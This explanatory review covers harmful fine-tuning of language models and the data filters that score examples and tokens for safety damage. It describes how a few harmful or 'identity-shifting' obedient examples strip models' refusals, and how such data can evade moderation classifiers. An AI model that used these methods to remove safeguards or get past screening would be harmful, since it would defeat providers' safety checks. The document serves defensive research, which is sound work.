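# Filtering fine-tuning data to keep language models safe: scoring risky examples and response segments with several safety-aligned models

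## What is harmful fine-tuning, and where does a data filter act?

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-aligned language model on data that makes it answer requests it used to refuse. Developers train safety-aligned models to refuse harmful requests while helping with ordinary ones. Companies then fine-tune these models, for example to give a support chatbot a house style, and this can weaken the refusals whether or not anyone intends it. A data filter defends against this before fine-tuning starts. It scores each training example, or each part of a response, for the damage it may do. It then removes the worst-scoring material from the dataset, or keeps it in the text but excludes it from the training objective.

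### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies prompts paired with desired responses, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights until those responses become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the loss as the negative log-probability of the responses given the prompts. Split into single tokens, it is

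$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the prompt of example $i$, and $y_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of its response. A response token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the optimiser gains most from the tokens the model finds least likely.

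Prompt tokens appear in the formula only as context, so training does not teach the model to produce them. A developer can treat part of a response the same way by deleting its terms from the sum, which is called loss masking. Commercial services already offer a coarse version that masks whole messages. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes chat files in which a customer can give an earlier assistant message a weight of 0. Training then leaves that message out of the loss but keeps it as context for the rest of the conversation.

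The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The optimiser takes small steps in the opposite direction. Because the loss is a sum over examples, each example has its own gradient, which shows how that example alone would move the weights. Some filters compare these gradients. Others compare hidden states, also called representations, which are the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. Llama-3-8B, a model common in this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Hidden states take less computation than gradients because they need only one forward pass through the model, while gradients also need a backward pass.

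Many developers do not update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft uses in its fine-tuning service, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Gradients shrink by the same factor, which helps when computing one for every example in a dataset.

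Models also learn to refuse through training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) names the two usual methods. One is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, including harmful requests paired with refusals. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Both methods store the refusal behaviour in ordinary weights, which later training can change.

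### Harmful examples and harmless-looking ones

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out the threat model that most of this literature shares. A user uploads a dataset in which a fraction $p$ of the examples is harmful, so that

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{D}_{B} + p\,\mathcal{D}_{H}$$

with $\mathcal{D}_B$ the ordinary task data and $\mathcal{D}_H$ the harmful data. A harmful example is openly harmful in content, such as a dangerous request with a compliant answer. Some users upload such examples on purpose. Others have gathered them by accident and lack the means to check, which the survey considers the more common case. The deliberate case worries providers more, because the harmful answers then come from the provider's own servers and the provider may be liable for them.

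A dataset with no harmful examples ($p = 0$) can still contain safety-degrading examples, which look harmless but make the model refuse less often after fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues established both threats in October 2023 and presented the work at the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface and Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat model, on their own machines. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful grade. Starting values differ between rows because the models were given different system prompts, the standing instructions placed before each request.

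| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

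The attack with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. None of the training examples appeared among the test requests, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising ten answers.

The identity-shifting examples are harder to classify. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the assistant takes on the name of an "absolutely obedient agent" and opens its replies to innocent requests by affirming its obedience. An attacker would write such data deliberately, yet it contains no toxic or sensitive wording. Harmful intent therefore doesn't always show in the data, which is all a filter can examine.

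Ordinary data did less damage, but this result is arguably more awkward because nobody was attacking the model, and the researchers had trained Llama-2 with Meta's recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The damage also depends on the dataset. Huang and colleagues report that training on SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, barely changed the harmfulness of a Llama-2 model that had gone through refusal training. Filtering ordinary data assumes that examples within a single dataset also differ, with some doing much more damage than others.

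Testing the model on its new task will not reveal the problem. In the same survey, task accuracy hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, but harmful answers became much more frequent.

### Who can run a filter, and what providers do

A filter fits most naturally at a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file, and the company trains the model and hosts the result, so it sees the data, holds the weights and controls the training. Huang and colleagues assume that the company also keeps two collections, harmful requests with refusals and harmful requests with compliant answers. Many filters use small collections like these as a reference set to compare training data against. The examples in them must differ from the attacker's, because a defender who already had the attack data wouldn't need a filter to find it. According to the survey, a defence should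 keep the fine-tuned model safe and let it perform the customer's task about as well as it would have without the defence, which rules out deleting the whole dataset.

A developer who cleans a public dataset before training an open-weight model can run the same filters, usually without facing an adversary. A customer of a closed service cannot access the weights of the target model, the one that will be fine-tuned. The customer therefore cannot compute its gradients or hidden states and has to score the data with another model as the source model.

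Providers disclose limited information about their checks. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's 2026 customer guide, the company tests each model after training in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. The guide does not describe any screening of uploaded files, but OpenAI does screen them. Qi and colleagues cite release notes from 2023 that mention this screening. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a customer reports an "unsafe training file" error on data the customer considers clean, and says they found no explanation of what triggers it. This is one user's account, but it illustrates how opaque screening can leave customers unable to repair a dataset because they do not know which examples were at fault.

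OpenAI is also leaving this market. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models and several open-weight ones, has been more explicit. The 2025 version of its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check on the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives the names of the categories. After training, a second check simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if the model gives harmful answers too often. Microsoft's 2026 data-privacy documentation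 describes the check on the trained model, for which the company logs only the verdict, but does not mention the check on the data.

These procedures examine the content of the data or the behaviour of the finished model. A behavioural test can in principle catch damage from harmless-looking data, but only after the provider has paid for the training run, and it does not identify the examples responsible. A filter that scores each example for its likely effect on refusals would identify them before training, but none of these documents describes such a filter.

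Researchers have also proposed defences for every other stage. Some prepare the model before any customer data arrives. Vaccine, which Akram and colleagues build on, trains the model to keep refusing while small disturbances shift its hidden states. Other defences change the fine-tuning itself, for instance by mixing refusals into the customer's data, and others repair the model afterwards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) uses an AI agent to audit for attacks, but notes that subtle damage from benign data remains a challenge. A data filter acts between the first two stages, after the customer has supplied the data and before the first weight update. It leaves the training algorithm alone or changes only which tokens count towards the loss, but it requires the provider to inspect customer data, which privacy rules or contracts may forbid.

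### What a content classifier measures

The most familiar kind of filter is a content classifier, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe against a list of hazard categories. OpenAI's moderation model similarly returns an overall flag, along with a flag and a score for each category, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

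Early classifiers missed most examples even in openly harmful training data. Qi and colleagues ran three of them on the 100 harmful examples from their own attack. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Perspective, a toxicity scorer, flagged 4% and 17%, and Detoxify, an open-source one, flagged 6% and 27%. GPT-4, using a detailed policy and rubric, gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness grade, so these low rates reflect the quality of the 2023 tools more than any inherent limit of classifiers.

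None of the tools flagged any of the identity-shifting examples, and even GPT-4 flagged none. The classifiers were judging whether the text itself was harmful, and a cheerful reply to a request for something funny about cats is harmless, so not flagging it was correct. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary datasets, citing studies in which Llama Guard, the OpenAI tool and a third classifier failed to find the examples that degrade safety.

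A classifier's output depends only on the text, but the damage is a change in a model's weights, so it also depends on which model is trained on that text. A filter aimed at safety-degrading examples therefore needs some signal from inside a model, such as a gradient or a hidden state. Classifiers remain useful against openly harmful examples, where the harm is visible in the text, though Akram and colleagues warn that paraphrasing or disguising such examples can get them past a filter.

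### Datasets, tests and the attack success rate

Most of the experiments use Alpaca and Dolly to represent ordinary training data. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, contains about 52,000 instructions with responses generated by an OpenAI model. Dolly, released the same year, contains about 15,000 examples that employees of the software company Databricks wrote. Both datasets cover everyday tasks such as summarising, brainstorming and answering factual questions, and neither was built to cause harm.

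To measure safety, researchers put a fixed list of harmful requests to the fine-tuned model. Three lists recur:

- HEx-PHI is the benchmark of Qi and colleagues. Its original version has 30 requests in each of 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies.
- HarmBench, from 2024, is broader, with 400 harmful behaviours in its text-only part and a purpose-trained classifier to grade the answers.
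- DirectHarm4 has 400 blunt requests in four categories, which its creators chose because fine-tuned models fail on them unusually often.

A judge, usually another language model, then reads each request together with the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that end in a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_j, r_j) = \text{harmful}\right]$$

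Here $q_j$ is a request, $r_j$ is the model's answer and $J$ is the judge's verdict. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the verdict is "harmful" and 0 otherwise. A lower ASR means a safer model. The name "attack success rate" comes from research on deliberate attacks, but researchers also use it when the training data was ordinary and there was no attacker.

An ASR is less precise than it looks. With 330 requests, each answer changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points, so Llama-2's starting ASR of 0.3% in the table above represents one harmful answer. Near 16%, the sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so a difference of that size between two filters, each tested once, is weak evidence that one is better.

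ASRs also depend on the judge. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top grade of 5, and counting 4s as well would have given equal or higher rates. Some researchers measure refusals instead, but a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing dangerous. In experiments by Akram and colleagues, the defence with the least harmful content was not the one that refused most often, though this was only an observed pattern from ten prompts and one run per setting. ASRs are therefore best compared within one paper, where the requests and the judge stay the same.

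## Why can harmless-looking examples weaken a model's refusals?

Most recent evidence indicates that after fine-tuning on ordinary data, a model's hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model refuses the harmful ones less often. Researchers disagree about which property of the data causes the change. Proposed causes include the compliance that every helpful answer demonstrates, the length and layout of the answers, their opening words, the direction in which they push the weights, and their resemblance to the model's original safety training. Others argue that badly chosen training settings cause much of the drop in refusals. The cause matters for filtering because a filter can only remove the property it measures.

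### Recognising harm but complying anyway

A refusal requires a model to recognise that a request is harmful and then to decline it. Zhang and colleagues looked for these two steps as separate directions in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 100 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' attack data and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. For the harmfulness direction, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the harmful prompts' states from the harmless ones'. For the compliance direction, they paired each prompt with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average state of the refusals from that of the compliant answers:

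$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h(\text{harmless prompts}) - \bar h(\text{harmful prompts}), \qquad v_{\text{comply}} = \bar h(\text{compliant answers}) - \bar h(\text{refusals})$$

Projecting a new hidden state onto one of these directions gives a single score. Because of the order of subtraction, a higher score on the first direction means the prompt looks less harmful.

The researchers checked the directions by pairing both harmful and harmless prompts with both compliant answers and refusals. The harmfulness direction separated the two kinds of prompt regardless of the answer, and the compliance direction separated the two kinds of answer after either kind of prompt. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so a model's activations can move along one without moving much along the other.

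Zhang and colleagues then ran the DirectHarm4 requests through the model before and after benign fine-tuning, and read the hidden state at the end of each request. From the middle layers onwards, the compliance score rose considerably, while the harmfulness score rose only slightly and stayed near zero. The small rise could mean that the model had begun to treat some harmful requests as harmless, so the researchers also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters both before and after training. The hidden states therefore still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but the plot cannot show whether the model used that distinction.

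In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with extra refusal training on 100 Alpaca examples. To compare its tendencies to refuse and comply across layers, they converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for the first word of the answer. Before fine-tuning, the scores for words that open a refusal overtook those for words that open a compliant answer in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher.

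The same researchers copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. This is limited evidence, since a model computes its next word almost directly from that state. Their recovery experiments are more informative. After a 100-example fine-tune, training on ten refusal examples brought the ASR back to 0%, which suggests the model could still recognize harmful requests. Starting each answer with an apology, without changing any weights, reduced the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the same model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with less refusal training. This second test is weaker evidence of what the model had retained, because an apology makes almost any model more likely to continue with a refusal.

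Audio models make it easier to study whether fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to detect harmful content or only its refusals. They pass sound through an encoder, and a language model then answers. Developers usually freeze the encoder during fine-tuning, so a recording reaches the language model in the same form before and after training. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models on harmless speech and found that the models still detected harmful content but had stopped refusing it. They argue that text models lose both abilities together, but the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues suggest otherwise.

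If rising compliance weakens refusals, a filter should score answers mainly by how strongly they express compliance rather than by topic. Zhang and colleagues built their filter, compliance DataShield, on this idea. But every helpful answer complies with a request, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the cumulative effect of all the examples. If so, removing the worst examples would reduce the damage but not end it. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), whose unrelated method is also called DataShield, add that safety may involve several directions in a model's hidden states, which a single average difference would not capture.

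### Long answers, lists and open questions

Flagged examples also tend to look alike. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LARF, a filter that compares the hidden states of training examples with those of a reference set. They counted list-style answers and measured answer length among the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked riskiest and the 1,000 it ranked safest. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the riskiest examples, then the dataset average, then the figure for the safest examples.

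| Dataset and scoring model | List-style answers per 1,000 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama-3 | 516 / 276 / 4 | 354 / 138 / 47 |
| Alpaca, Llama-3.1 | 872 / 276 / 5 | 349 / 138 / 48 |
| Alpaca, Qwen2.5 | 558 / 276 / 4 | 333 / 138 / 26 |
| Dolly, Llama-3 | 222 / 80 / 0 | 320 / 75 / 14 |
| Dolly, Llama-3.1 | 201 / 80 / 3 | 269 / 75 / 19 |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5 | 177 / 80 / 11 | 225 / 75 / 14 |

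The pattern also held for code, mathematics and medical questions. The medical dataset, PubMedQA, contains almost no lists, but the examples that Llama-3 ranked riskiest were still longer than average (93 tokens compared with 54). The LARF researchers suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests briefly, and that long, point-by-point answers disrupt this tendency.

Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in length with their own filter, and a difference in the type of task. Dolly labels each example by category. Brainstorming and open questions were much more common among the high-risk examples, while classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage dominated the low-risk ones. Their published examples show the contrast:

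- A high-risk example asks for views on parenting, and the answer is a long, emotional reflection on its good and bad days.
- Another asks for quick ways to lose all one's money. The answer is a numbered list that includes roulette and obscure cryptocurrencies, after some stray text that seems to belong to a different task.
- A third asks how to trick a parent into believing that the writer is too ill for school, and the answer explains how to fake a temperature.
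- The low-risk examples include a one-sentence answer about a biologist's research, drawn from a supplied biography, and a reply that cats do not have wings.

A strict content classifier might flag the school example, which involves a small deception, but not the parenting one.

The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. Refusals in a reference set are usually short and harmful answers are usually long, so a filter that compares new examples with both could respond to length as well as safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias in unadjusted gradient scores, which favour short answers even though these do not always do more damage. The length of the flagged examples is therefore weak evidence that length itself causes harm.

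Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state, without using any harmful examples as a reference, and drew 100 examples from a cluster of list-format questions. They then took a Llama-2 model that they had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on those 100 examples. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.3% to 69.7%. One hundred openly harmful examples raised the score to 64.0%, and all 52,000 Alpaca examples raised it to only 32.3%.

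This result shows that a small, harmless-looking set of lists can do as much damage as an openly harmful one. The list format may not be the cause, because the 100 examples were also very similar to one another, and Hsiung and colleagues think the model overfitted to that similarity. If they are right, an example's risk depends partly on the rest of the dataset, and a filter that scores each example alone would miss that part of the risk.

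Filtering by form also removes useful training data. A developer building a brainstorming assistant, for example, needs the long, open-ended answers that these filters rank as most dangerous. Zhang and colleagues raise the same problem for tasks that require lengthy reasoning.

### The first words of an answer

Refusals usually begin in a recognisable way, and an answer that begins by agreeing to help is likely to continue. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, therefore examined the damage one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals 0 when the two are identical. At each token they computed the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original safe model, $D^{s}_{\text{KL}}$, and the divergence between the fine-tuned model and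 one deliberately trained on harmful data, $D^{h}_{\text{KL}}$. They then took the difference:

$$\Delta \text{KL} = D^{s}_{\text{KL}} - D^{h}_{\text{KL}}$$

A high value means that the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved away from the safe model's and towards the harmful model's. Suppose the safe model opens with a refusal 95% of the time, the harmful model 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 30% of the time. The fine-tuned model's divergence is then about 1.50 from the safe model and 0.15 from the harmful one, a difference of 1.35.

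The largest shifts occurred in the first few tokens, where refusals gave way to openings that signal willingness to help. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the HEx-PHI requests. Models trained on their high-risk examples diverged most from the original model at the start of the answer, while models trained on low-risk examples hardly diverged.

These findings suggest a very simple defence, excluding the start of every answer from the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues tried this by masking the first five tokens of each response. The model was safer on HEx-PHI than after standard fine-tuning but performed worse on SlimOrca, a test of general instruction-following. Early tokens often carry information the task requires. In a sentiment dataset with one-word answers, for example, this rule would remove everything the model was supposed to learn.

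The rule would also leave some of the damage in place. The researchers found marked shifts at later positions, including the seventh token. Some of the tokens, such as "crime", were obviously linked to harm, while others looked innocuous. They concluded that a filter should score tokens individually, as their method, TOSS, does.

The position account doesn't fit easily with the findings on length. A 350-token list and a one-line answer each have one opening, so if the opening caused nearly all the damage, the rest of the list should matter little. The scattered later shifts may explain some of the difference, but these experiments did not vary length and position separately.

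### Drift in the weights

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's weights. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of two harmful datasets and called the resulting change in weights a "danger direction". They built a "safety direction" in the same way from a copy trained to prefer safe answers. Moving the original weights along a danger direction made the model less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer.

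They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far its weights had moved along each direction at every step $t$:

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$ and $V$ is the direction. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights moved steadily along both danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. The movement first grew from 0 to 6, while a safety score from a separate reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Apparently, the model's safety declined only slightly until the drift reached a certain level, then fell quickly.

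The same drift appeared in three models on both Alpaca and Dolly, although the decline was more even for Llama-3.1 on Alpaca. The drift also grew with the amount of data. When the number of Alpaca examples increased from 3,000 to 50,000, the final movement along one danger direction rose from about 8 to 12 and the safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

The contrast between the danger and safety directions may be exaggerated because Wang and colleagues built them with different methods. They used supervised fine-tuning for the danger directions, as they did for the benign training, but preference training for the safety direction. Some of the benign training's overlap with the danger directions could therefore come from the shared method. The experiment still offers a plausible reason why individually harmless examples can together weaken refusals. It also implies that a filter should grade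 every example on a continuous scale, and that the examples left after removing a fixed share of a very large dataset may still cause enough drift for a collapse.

Conflicting gradients are a related explanation. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients for a new task and for safety tend to point in opposing directions, so learning the task undoes some of the safety training. If a few strongly conflicting examples caused most of the loss of safety, filtering them out could solve the problem.

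Guo and colleagues tested that prediction. They used two existing ranking methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least gradient conflict, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on them. Before this training, the versions had ASRs between 0% and 6.2%. Afterward, the ASR was 53% to 55% with the first method, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. It was 62% to 71% with the second method, which raised the ASR more than random examples did in one version. Choosing low-conflict examples usually helped, but it did not come close to preserving the refusals.

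Their own explanation is that refusal depends on a narrow part of the model. They measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in each block of weights, using the average

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct refusal for request $i$. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer. The equivalent figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. If refusals rest on so few sensitive directions, nearly any update could disturb them, and a filter would have to compare degrees of harm because no ordinary example would be entirely safe.

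### Resemblance to harmful or safety data

Hsiung and colleagues studied the data that originally taught the model to refuse. They suspected that refusals break more easily when the new task resembles that data. To test this, they built safety training sets that varied in their similarity to a given task, trained models on them, and then fine-tuned the models on that task.

Similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data appears to have a modest, inconsistent effect on how harmful a model becomes. With 5,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca led to a harmfulness score of 44.7% when the safety data resembled Alpaca and 39.7% when it did not. The gap widened to 10.3 points when the researchers also mixed refusals into the Alpaca data. But with 1,000 safety examples, randomly chosen safety data led to a higher score (56.3%) than highly similar data (48.3%). When the fine-tuning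 data was openly harmful, the dissimilar 5,000-example set also led to a slightly higher score than the similar one.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, which compared three instruction datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and ORCA, with a public safety dataset. ORCA was the most similar to the safety data but did almost no damage, with an attack success rate of 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. Dolly and Alpaca produced rates of 16.0% and 18.5%. This does not directly contradict the result from Hsiung and colleagues, because all the similarity scores were extremely low and the two studies measured similarity differently.

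Roh and colleagues instead measured how similar harmless examples were to harmful requests, and found that training on the most similar ones sometimes weakened refusals greatly. When they fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on a random quarter of a set of harmless spoken questions, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. When they used the quarter whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests, the share rose to 87.1%.

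The most harmful kind of similarity also differed between models. Among three outside measures, similarity in meaning weakened Kimi-Audio's refusals most, while similarity in sound, such as voice and intonation, weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's most. For a third model, Audio Flamingo 3, a mixture of the two generally had the strongest effect. The results were noisy, and training on a random three-quarters of the data raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 32.7%. Even so, they suggest that a dataset's risk depends on how the target model represents it, which is a problem for any filter that relies on one source model.

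A provider acting on Hsiung and colleagues' account could compare a customer's dataset with the safety data used to train each of its models, then offer the model with the least overlap instead of removing any data. This requires access to the safety data, which the researchers recommend keeping private so that attackers cannot exploit the overlap.

### How much the training settings matter

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training choices cause much of the loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of training passes and the number of batches whose gradients they combined for each update. Better settings reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 15.96% to 4.62%, with similar scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. They measured the ASR by searching answers for typical refusal phrases, a cruder method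 than using a judge model.

They reduced it further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\eta$ close to 1, the averaged model changes slowly and stays near the original weights. This method required neither safety data nor a filter. It also fits the drift account, in which a model remains fairly safe until its weights move too far.

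Guo and colleagues' results support this objection. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI after they trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA. Two had already received extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000.

| Model version | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
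|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

Updating all the weights on just 100 examples also reduced the standard model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, it fell only to 68.2%. The full update used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which Kim and colleagues had found too high for Llama-2. The high rate probably helps explain why even the low-conflict examples did so much damage in Guo and colleagues' test, since updating all the weights at that rate may break refusals whatever the data.

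Under gentler training, the choice of data makes a large difference. The LARF researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3 on 1,000 Alpaca examples at a time. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 52% after training on the examples they ranked riskiest, 25% after training on random ones and 0.75% after training on those they ranked safest.

A developer should therefore tune the training settings before adding a filter, and a fair test of a filter should compare it with well-tuned training on the unfiltered data. But gentler training does not make filtering unnecessary. After LoRA training with 5,000 examples, all three of Guo and colleagues' models still answered between 31% and 59% of harmful requests.

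## How do filters score whole examples with gradients or learned weights?

These filters estimate how training on each example would affect a model's refusals, then remove the examples predicted to weaken them most. Some compute the estimate from gradients, and others learn a weight for every example in the dataset. The rankings often separate very damaging examples from mild ones, but a method that works on one model can fail on another. The filters have also worked much better on openly harmful examples than on ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals.

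### What one training step does to safety

Suppose a provider has a reference set of harmful requests paired with refusals. The model's average loss on those refusals, $\mathcal{L}_s$, works as a safety loss, because it rises as refusals become less probable. One step of gradient descent on a training example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

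If the step is small, the safety loss changes roughly in proportion to the movement, at the rate given by its own gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \left\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_s(\theta),\ \theta'-\theta \right\rangle$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\left\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla\mathcal{L}_s(\theta) \right\rangle$$

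The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the inner product is positive and the step makes refusals more likely, whereas opposing directions make them less likely.

Imagine a model with only two weights, a safety gradient of $(2, -1)$ and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Example | Gradient | Inner product | Change in safety loss | Cosine |
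|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 5 | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −4 | +0.04 | −0.80 |
| D | (−10, 20) | −40 | +0.40 | −0.80 |

Training on example A strengthens refusals, training on B doesn't affect them, and training on C weakens them. D's gradient points in the same direction as C's but is ten times as long, so the inner product makes D look ten times as risky. The cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, is the same for C and D.

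The length of a gradient depends on more than safety. Wang and colleagues traced the bias towards short answers to two tokens with high loss: the first token of an answer, and the token that ends an answer after only a few words. A long answer averages these losses over many tokens, but a short one has few tokens to average over, so its gradient is large. Yet when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the shortest answers in Dolly, about three tokens each, the attack success rate was only 1.8%.

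The formula describes a single small step from the starting weights. Real training takes hundreds of steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradients, and each step changes the gradients of later examples.

### Bi-Anchoring

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, applied this argument to harmless-looking data. Their method, Bi-Anchoring, compares each example's gradient with two averages. One comes from harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other from the same requests with refusals:

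$$s(z) = \langle g(z),\, \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, \bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

A high score means that a gradient step on $z$ would make harmful answers more probable relative to refusals. As reference data, He and colleagues used only ten requests about illegal activities, each with one harmful answer and one refusal. They normalised the gradients to counter the bias towards short answers, and computed them from only the first ten tokens of each response, where they found the signal clearest.

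They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. The ASR averaged 66.5% over five runs, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones. On Dolly, the ASR was 53.3% for the highest-scoring examples and 8.2% for random ones.

The refusals in the reference set were essential. When the researchers scored Alpaca against only the average of the harmful answers, the 100 lowest-scoring examples were as harmful as the highest-scoring ones (ASRs of 53.1% and 46.6%). When they used the averages of both the harmful answers and the refusals, the lowest-scoring examples gave an ASR of just 3.8%. One possible reason is that harmful answers and refusals share many features unrelated to safety, such as fluent English, and subtracting one average from the other removes them.

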